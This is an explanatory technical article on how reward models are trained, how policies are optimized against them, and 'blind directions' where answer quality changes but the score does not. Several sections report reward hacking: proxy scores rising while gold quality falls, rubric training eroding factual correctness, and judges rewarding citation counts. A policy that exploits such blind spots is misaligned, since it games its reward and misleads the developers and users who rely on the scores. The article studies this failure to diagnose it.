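# Blind directions in reward models and how policy optimization exploits them

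## How reward models are trained and how policies are optimized against them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use it in place of human judges when training a language model, because training requires far more judgements than people could provide. Every reward model makes some errors, such as rewarding padding, which should not count. A blind direction is the opposite kind of error, in which a response can get better or worse for its readers while its score hardly changes. The effect on the language model depends on how the reward model learned to score responses and how training uses those scores.

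The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to produce InstructGPT in three steps: fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons of outputs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives the language model's outputs. Miao, Ding and colleagues still describe these steps as the standard pipeline in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025).

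### From comparisons to a score

Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores, so labelers compare answers instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public set of human judgements on model answers. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was true at the model's last update and a recommendation to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The two answers differ in correctness, length and caution, but the label records only which one the annotator preferred.

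To get from such labels to a score, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

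Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 2.7 has no meaning by itself. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to further training.

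The function $r$ is usually a language model with its last layer swapped out. A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and normally uses the final one to predict the next word. A reward model instead multiplies the final hidden state $\phi(x,y)$ by a single weight vector $w$, the reward head:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$$

The vector $\phi$ has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. The head reduces this vector to a single number. If $\phi$ stays fixed, fitting $w$ is ordinary logistic regression on the differences $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$. In practice, developers usually train the whole network together with the head, so $\phi$ changes too.

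The resulting reward models are fairly accurate, within the limits of noisy labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a subset of comparisons. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The 6.7-billion-parameter version approached the accuracy of a single human.

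### Scoring answers, steps or checklists

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, no learned model is necessary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward in this case as 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Such a reward does not identify which step of a long solution went wrong. To provide this information, a process reward model scores each reasoning step in light of the steps before it, and training can use the sum of these scores.

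*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that process models, which score each step, are often better than outcome models at picking the best of several multi-step solutions. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. The noisier step scores can also lead to severe reward hacking, where the score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

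Rubric judges are a newer alternative for questions with no checkable answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, and labels every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model then judges the response against the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of met criteria, with credit for avoiding any that carry a negative weight. A rubric is easier to inspect than a weight vector with thousands of entries, but it is still a proxy.

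### What the optimization aims at

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability for every possible response to a prompt. The number it earns from the reward model is the proxy reward, and the quality that number is meant to measure is the true reward. Training does not simply maximize the proxy. It subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on demonstrations:

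$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but not in which direction. Stiennon and colleagues say it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

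This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in a few lines. Write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, merge it with the logarithm inside the KL term, and the objective becomes

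$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, adds that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy must be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound. $\pi^*$ has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, and several fields seem to have found this form independently.

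The odds between two responses show how strong the reweighting is:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of one and set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A score lead of 0.3 multiplies a response's odds over another by about 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.03. Small errors in the score can therefore have large effects on the policy's output. If two responses have equal scores, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy.

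Real training only approaches this optimum. The common algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which sample responses, score them and raise the probability of those that scored better than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the expected score with a second learned network and limits the size of each update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, PPO fell well short of it after two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

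Best-of-N needs no training. It draws $N$ responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its distance from the reference policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 6 nats for $N = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $N = 60{,}000$. Researchers like it because they can adjust the optimization pressure by changing $N$, though higher pressure requires more sampling.

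### When the proxy rises and the true reward falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Light optimization improved them, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward, under the name "gold". It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxies on 90,000 of them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold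 score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. The team chose that formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested its prediction at $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 were barely better than chance.

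One question from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the failure. Among 10 samples, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, with a proxy score almost four times as high and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes that the gold model also scored highly, so results for single questions are much noisier than the averages.

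Noise alone would probably not produce such a curve. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting on the proxy still raises the gold score, though by less than it raises the proxy score. They mainly suspect that the gold score falls because the policy leaves the range of responses on which the proxy was trained. As another possible cause, they mention a proxy that does not depend on relevant features, which is close to a blind direction.

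The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

### How much the number of comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

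The argument behind it treats optimization as picking a winner from a crowd. Give every possible response an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the sigmoid function above). A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and it carries no information about any other. Suppose a fraction $p$ of responses suits a given prompt. The most a policy can then do is choose the best of about $2pM$ candidates, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A budget of $K$ nats separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

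$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain over the reference policy. The budget should therefore grow with $\log M$: twice as many comparisons justify about 0.7 nats more.

The team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward under best-of-N, with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy hardly distinguish the two, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit very slightly better. The square root has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Returns diminish steeply under either curve. Over the whole range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by 40% as the data grow 500-fold.

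Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest data set covers two prompts and their largest a thousand. The curve therefore doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of a wider range of prompts. They tested best-of-N and a sampled version of the exponential reweighting without training a policy, and none of the labels came from humans.

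This study and that of Gao and colleagues both measure the true reward of a response as one number from a bigger model. This leaves a more basic gap for blind directions, because the curves show when the total drops but not which quality dropped. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the qualities separately. They trained a policy on medical and scientific questions with a strong rubric judge, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, but the same kind of judges without the rubrics preferred the model from before training. Completeness had improved, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. The team suspects this happened because the rubrics mostly gave credit for things being present in the answer, though their evidence is correlational.

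Optimizing a policy against a reward model can change a quality that the model does not score, even though the formula for the optimal policy leaves the relative odds of equally scored responses unchanged.

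## What makes a direction blind

Suppose that readers judge an answer by two features, its clarity $c$ and its accuracy $a$, and care three times as much about accuracy. The true reward is then

$$r^*(c,a) = c + 3a$$

A reward model has learned a weight of 1 for clarity and 0 for accuracy:

$$r(c,a) = 1\cdot c + 0\cdot a = c$$

A direction is a line along which a response can change, either in the space of its measurable features or in the space of the network's hidden activations. It is blind if the true reward changes along it but the proxy reward hardly does. In this reward model, for example, fixing a factual mistake raises accuracy by one unit and the true reward by 3 but leaves the proxy reward unchanged, so accuracy is a blind direction.

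How small a change in score counts as "hardly" depends on the KL penalty. Under a weak penalty, even small score gaps shift the odds between responses, so a direction can affect the policy even if it changes the score little compared with the overall spread of scores. The exact zero in the example is an idealization.

### Testing by slope and by edit

The definition has a local form and a counterfactual form. The local form looks at slopes. For a response with features $z$ and a direction $v$, it requires

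$$\nabla r(z)^\top v \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla r^*(z)^\top v \neq 0$$

The counterfactual form compares two responses. Someone edits one feature of $y$ to produce $y'$, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether

$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r^*(x,y') - r^*(x,y) \neq 0$$

In the clarity and accuracy example the two forms agree because both rewards are linear, but for a neural network they can disagree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which is about attributing a network's output to its inputs, gives a one-variable case. The function $f(z) = 1 - \max(0, 1-z)$ rises from 0 at $z=0$ to 1 at $z=1$ and is flat after that, so its slope at $z=2$ is zero. If $z$ is the number of sources that support an answer, then for an answer with two sources this direction is blind by the local test, even though deleting both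 sources lowers the score from 1 to 0. Because the score has saturated, a small policy update gets no signal about sources at that point, but a policy that stopped citing them altogether would lose reward.

Editing one feature at a time can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss the function $\min(z_1, z_2)$, which could describe a score equal to the lower of an answer's relevance and correctness. Starting from $(0,0)$, raising either feature alone leaves the score at 0, but raising both to 1 increases it to 1. Testing each feature separately would therefore suggest two blind directions, even though the score depends on both features.

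Researchers already use the counterfactual calculation to look for the opposite fault, in which a reward model responds to changes it should ignore. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response $y$ of a pair as $y'$, changing its formatting, tone or wordiness but not its content, and records how far the score margin over the rejected response moves. The rejected response stays fixed, so its score cancels and the result is $|r(x,y) - r(x,y')|$. A large value is bad in this test because the content hasn't changed, whereas a blind direction gives a value near zero even when the content changes.

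The closest published definition of blindness uses averages. Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, study systems that turn questions into database queries, which developers usually train with a reward of 1 if the query returns the right result and 0 otherwise. For the question "How many female students are enrolled?", a query that needlessly pulls in a table of courses still returns the right count, and earns the same reward as a clean query. The paper measures a reward's sensitivity to an error type as

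$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error absent}]\,\big|$$

This measure is easier to estimate than the effect of an edit, since it requires only a set of scored queries, but it is correlational. If clear answers also tend to be accurate, accurate answers will have higher average scores even under a reward model that rewards clarity and gives accuracy no weight. The measure will then miss the blindness that an edit would expose.

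### Why the true reward has to change

Without the condition on the true reward, almost every direction would be blind. The reward head is linear, so moving the hidden state in any direction perpendicular to the weight vector $w$ doesn't change the score. A $d$-dimensional space has $d-1$ independent directions of this kind, or 4,095 out of 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. Most of them are presumably harmless, because the hidden state also carries information about wording, grammar and what might come next, and much of that shouldn't affect a quality score.

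A simple case shows how few of these directions need be harmful. Suppose the true reward were also linear in the hidden state, with weights $w^*$ that do not point the same way as $w$. It too would ignore $d-1$ dimensions, and the two sets would share $d-2$. This leaves a single independent direction that the proxy ignores and the true reward does not:

$$u = w^* - \frac{w^\top w^*}{w^\top w}\, w$$

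With $w = (1,0)$ and $w^* = (1,3)$, the formula gives $u = (0,3)$, which is the accuracy axis. Of the dimensions that a LLaMA 7B head ignores, 4,094 would be harmless and one harmful. The real true reward is unlikely to be this simple, and different prompts would probably have different vectors $w^*$, but the number of dimensions a head ignores is a very poor measure of how blind it is.

Blindness can also arise before the head. If the network gives an accurate and an inaccurate answer the same hidden state, no choice of $w$ can separate them. The hidden activations then contain no blind direction to find, so only editing the text reveals the blindness.

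### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

The idea that a network can be harmfully insensitive comes from research on image classifiers. Researchers there had concentrated on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier switch its label although a person sees no difference. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described the complementary failure, in which a person sees a different object and the classifier's output stays the same. Their definition has the same two conditions as a blind direction. With $G$ for the network's output and $o$ for the label a human would give, an invariance-based adversarial example is a changed image $x'$ such that

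$$G(x') = G(x) \quad\text{and}\quad o(x') \neq o(x)$$

To produce such images, the team built a classifier that can also run in reverse. Its final layer holds as many numbers as the input image, but only a small part of them (1,000 for ImageNet, one per class) decides the label. The team combined this part from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, within the 24.7% to 30.4% range of three common networks. Gradient descent found images of this kind for a standard network too, though their scores matched only approximately.

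High test accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position gave away the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but when the team removed the pixel, it got 74% wrong. The network had learned the easy cue and made little use of the digit's shape. The usual classification loss allows this because it rewards a correct label whether or not the network uses all the evidence for it, and the Bradley-Terry loss is of the same type.

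In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a classifier whose blind directions are known exactly. It distinguishes points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions, by measuring each point's distance from the center with 10 of the coordinates left out. For a typical point, these coordinates contribute about 2% of the squared distance, so the classifier is nearly perfect on test data. But changing only those 10 coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output.

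The same paper showed that the standard defense against tiny changes can make blindness worse. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same label, so no change can fool it, but it is blind to everything. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why less extreme defenses have the same tendency. Developers typically train a classifier to keep its label under any change up to a certain size. Suppose that altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, while sliding the 3 slightly to one side alters 40. If the limit is below 20, the classifier may still mislabel the shifted 3, but if it is 40, the classifier is trained to call the 5 a 3. A better measure of size would solve this, but the paper proves that constructing one that always places images with the same label closer together than images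 with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

To test this on handwritten digits, the team generated 100 images by changing 26 pixels on average, and 40 people helped to label the test images. For 55 of the 100, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. On images whose human label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time. Five networks built for robustness agreed only 27% to 58% of the time, although two of them were designed to resist a different kind of change. Another network was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness. It matched human labels on 63% of the automatically generated images within that limit and on 12% of those made by hand. The proof was still correct, because the network kept its original labels as guaranteed even when people saw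 a new digit.

In text, too, a small edit can matter more than a large one. Inserting "not" can reverse a claim, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. The experiments with digits don't show how large the effect would be for a reward model, but they are a reason to test for blindness after any training meant to make scores stable.

### Telling blindness from similar conditions

Several other conditions resemble a blind direction or share its symptoms:

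| Condition | Proxy reward along the direction | True reward along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Blind direction | Hardly changes | Changes |
| Wanted invariance | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Spurious sensitivity | Changes | Hardly changes |
| Uncovered direction | May do either, since the data do not settle it | May do either |
| Flat score | Hardly changes, and neither does it along any other direction in which the policy's responses vary | May do either |

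*reWordBench* (2025) tests whether reward models keep their scores steady when an input's form changes but its meaning doesn't. This invariance is desirable, but a score alone can't distinguish it from blindness. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, from the Skywork and Qwen families. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier moved either model's score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, as it should. When solutions were paired with the wrong questions, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's mostly stayed near its original value, which is a serious fault.

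Training can confuse the two as well. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of responses that differ only in features that should not count, marks them as ties, and penalizes any score gap $\Delta$ between them with

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. The method also trains on pairs with real differences in quality, to keep the model sensitive to those. If a pair marked as a tie in fact differs in quality, however, the same penalty will train a blind direction.

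Spurious sensitivity is easy to see when several answers are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles winner, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles winner, at −19.3. The paper treats any score gap below a tolerance $\epsilon$ as a tie. It measures discriminative ability, the chance that a better answer beats a worse one by more than $\epsilon$, separately from specificity, the chance that two equally good answers tie. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork had a discriminative ability of 83.3% on this prompt but a specificity of only 25%.

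Blindness lowers discriminative ability, and spurious sensitivity lowers specificity. The Wimbledon example shows a little of both problems. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, effectively tied with Farah's correct answer. Benchmarks that use only pairs with a clear winner can't detect low specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues show that a reward model can rank all such pairs correctly and still score equally good answers differently.

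A direction is uncovered when the answers in each preference pair don't differ along it. If the answers in each pair are always equally accurate, for example, the labels provide no information about how much weight accuracy should get. The learned weight could be zero, which makes the reward model blind to accuracy, or it could be large and wrong. A reward model can also be blind to a direction that the data cover well, for instance when labelers miss errors in the answers.

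A flat score instead slows training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the score over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two random responses. They prove that when this variance is low, a policy-gradient method takes a long time to raise any reward, including the true one, by a given amount, however accurately the model ranks responses. The lower bound on this time scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold.

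In one experiment, a strong reward model served as the true reward. A second version ranked every pair of responses the same way but had its scores squeezed together, which gave it a variance of 0.111. Training with this version raised the true reward considerably more slowly than training with less accurate models whose variances were between 0.314 and 0.630. Flatness also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical responses but similar scores to another's.

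A reward model with a blind direction can still produce scores that vary widely. In the clarity and accuracy example, the variance of the score is the variance of clarity. If the policy's answers differ widely in clarity, training will be fast, but none of the signal will reflect accuracy. Viswanathan and colleagues similarly criticize using variance as a measure of quality, because variance between answers helps training when the answers differ in quality but harms it when they are equally good.

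### Three hard cases

A test of whether a reward model is blind to the question must change the true reward as well as the input. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) deleted the question from the input and found that scores generally changed less than when it deleted other parts. But deleting the question doesn't make the solution worse, and it is unclear what the true reward of an answer to no question would be. Attaching the solution to a different question does lower the true reward, because a correct solution to the wrong problem is useless to the person who asked. By this test, the Qwen model above is blind to relevance in many cases. The policy can't change the question during training, but it can solve a different problem from the one posed, and a score with this blindness would not penalize it for doing so.

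Other scorers are blind only in some regions. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) inserted about one false or harmful statement per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each was paired with a response that had true or harmless statements in the same places and was otherwise identical. GPT-4o, used as a judge, detected the errors fairly well in responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but less well as length increased, and it did worst on errors in the middle. A Skywork classifier was much less affected by length and did better when errors came near the end. Factual accuracy is therefore not a blind direction for GPT-4o in short answers, but it becomes closer to one as answers get longer. A test on short answers would miss this problem, and a policy whose answers grow longer would move into the region where GPT-4o detects fewer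 errors.

*LongRM* (2025) reports a sharper drop in accuracy as the source text gets longer. Some models were nearly 100% accurate on questions about a document when the context was under 1,000 tokens, but all of them fell below 50% at 4,000. This is weaker evidence of blindness than the matched insertions. Chance-level accuracy shows that the scores don't track quality, but the scores may still vary widely for other reasons. Some of the failures were also judgments in the wrong format.

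Whether a direction counts as blind can depend on how one divides up the features. Suppose a scorer counts citations but never checks them. If readers don't value extra citations for their own sake, its sensitivity to the count is spurious. Replacing a real reference with an invented one makes the answer worse but leaves the count unchanged, so the scorer is blind to whether sources exist. An audit that treats "citations" as a single feature would find that the score responds to it and might conclude that there is no problem.

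Such scorers are plausible. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) built a simple judge from four hand-coded features and found that it preferred the output of post-trained models (models trained further after their initial training on text) in about 86% of pairs. This preference came almost entirely from the number of citations, which rose from an average of 0.09 per response to 1.31. The study found no support for the stronger idea that scholarly-looking fabrications fool the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models as judges of scientific answers. People preferred more varied citations but fewer of them overall. The language models had some stronger preferences about citations than people did, although they could not see the cited sources.

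### The missing gradient

If the policy could adjust clarity and accuracy separately, a reward model with weight 1 on clarity and 0 on accuracy would reward only changes in clarity. Its score doesn't depend on accuracy, so a policy-gradient update gets no direct signal to make answers more or less accurate. Under the optimal policy formula, the share of accurate answers among equally clear ones likewise stays the same as in the reference policy.

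Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues prove a version of this for database queries. A response's advantage is its reward minus the baseline used by the policy-gradient method. If queries with and without some error earn the same average reward, and the baseline equals the overall average reward, then both groups have an average advantage of zero. In their simulation, needless joins that never affected the result were still at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 training steps, while visible errors in the filter conditions fell from 30% to 0.4%. When 30% of the join errors did affect the result, the join error rate fell to 5.4% within 500 steps.

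In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, factual correctness declined while the policy's rubric reward improved. This is puzzling because the proxy reward does not reward the policy for lowering accuracy. Under the theorem, an unrewarded feature can still change through correlation with rewarded features or through sampling noise. The simulated policy had an independent probability for each kind of error, but a language model has no such separate controls.

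## How preference data leave directions undetermined

A reward model can fit its training comparisons almost perfectly and still give accuracy no weight, because many different rewards fit the same comparisons. More data rules out some of these rewards only if it contains the missing information.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible when data are unlimited. They treat behavior as a sequence of steps, each with its own reward. For a language model, a step could be one token and a complete sequence one response. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare every pair many times, the learner knows each win probability $P$ exactly and can recover the reward gap from it:

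$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Comparisons of complete sequences leave the reward ambiguous in two ways. One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole sequence these terms cancel, except for a constant that is the same for every sequence, so shaping moves credit between steps without changing which sequence is better. The other is that the reward can take any value on steps that can never occur.

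Neither affects the optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, steps that were impossible may become possible, and the comparisons do not constrain their reward.

Labelers' inconsistency is useful because it provides information about the size of the gaps in quality between answers. If labelers always chose the better answer, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the answers. Skalse and colleagues show that order alone isn't enough when outcomes involve chance. The exponential reweighting in the optimal policy formula also depends on the size of the gaps.

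Under these ideal conditions, no blind direction would exist among possible responses, because any feature that changes the true reward also changes some win probability. But real comparisons are finite, cover a tiny share of possible pairs, and come from people who don't follow the preference model exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the learned reward as only partially identified and limited to the range of responses the comparisons cover.

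### How much comparisons reveal about each weight

For a linear reward $w^\top\phi$, it's possible to calculate how much the data reveal about each weight. Let $\Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the features of two answers. Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood of the observed labels falls as the weights move away from their best values. One comparison contributes, as Liu and colleagues show,

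$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top\Delta)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 1/4, when the comparison is a coin toss. Suppose that most comparisons are nearly even and that the features vary independently within pairs. With $v_j$ for the variance of the difference in feature $j$, the information about its weight and the resulting standard error are roughly

$$I_j \approx \frac{N}{4}\,v_j, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_j \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{N v_j}}$$

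where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Only variation within pairs counts, not variation between prompts.

Suppose the true weights are 1 for clarity and 3 for accuracy, and there are 10,000 comparisons. The within-pair variance is 1 for clarity but 0.0004 for accuracy, so the answers in a typical pair differ in accuracy by only 0.02. If they are equally clear, the more accurate one wins 51.5% of the time. The standard errors are about 0.02 for clarity and 1 for accuracy, which puts the clarity weight between about 0.96 and 1.04 but the accuracy weight anywhere from about 1 to 5. These figures are approximate because some pairs differ so much in clarity that the winner is easy to predict, which makes those comparisons less informative. If the differences are normally distributed, accounting for this raises the standard errors to about 0.026 and 1.1.

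When features don't vary independently, the covariance matrix of feature differences takes the place of the separate variances:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

For any direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top\Sigma u$ is the average squared difference along $u$ within pairs. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular, and each one's eigenvalue is the average squared difference along it. A small eigenvalue marks an uncovered direction. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.0004, and the smaller one belongs to accuracy. In a real reward model, an uncovered direction may be a mixture of features with no simple name. Auditors can use small eigenvalues to find suspect directions, but an eigenvalue doesn't show what weight the model learned for a direction or whether readers care about it.

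Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a minimal case. Two answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is the same in both, so its entry in $\Sigma$ is zero, however often people compare them. The paper also proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

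$$\sqrt{(\hat w - w^*)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)(\hat w - w^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N} + \lambda B^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is an assumed limit on the size of the weights, $\lambda$ is any positive number, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ (no longer the discount) is smaller when comparisons can be more lopsided. An error $e$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ contributes $e\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}$ to the left side. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the guarantee for accuracy is therefore 50 times weaker than the one for clarity. When $\mu$ is zero, the bound on $e$ can't fall below $CB$, so it adds little to the assumed limit on the size of the weights.

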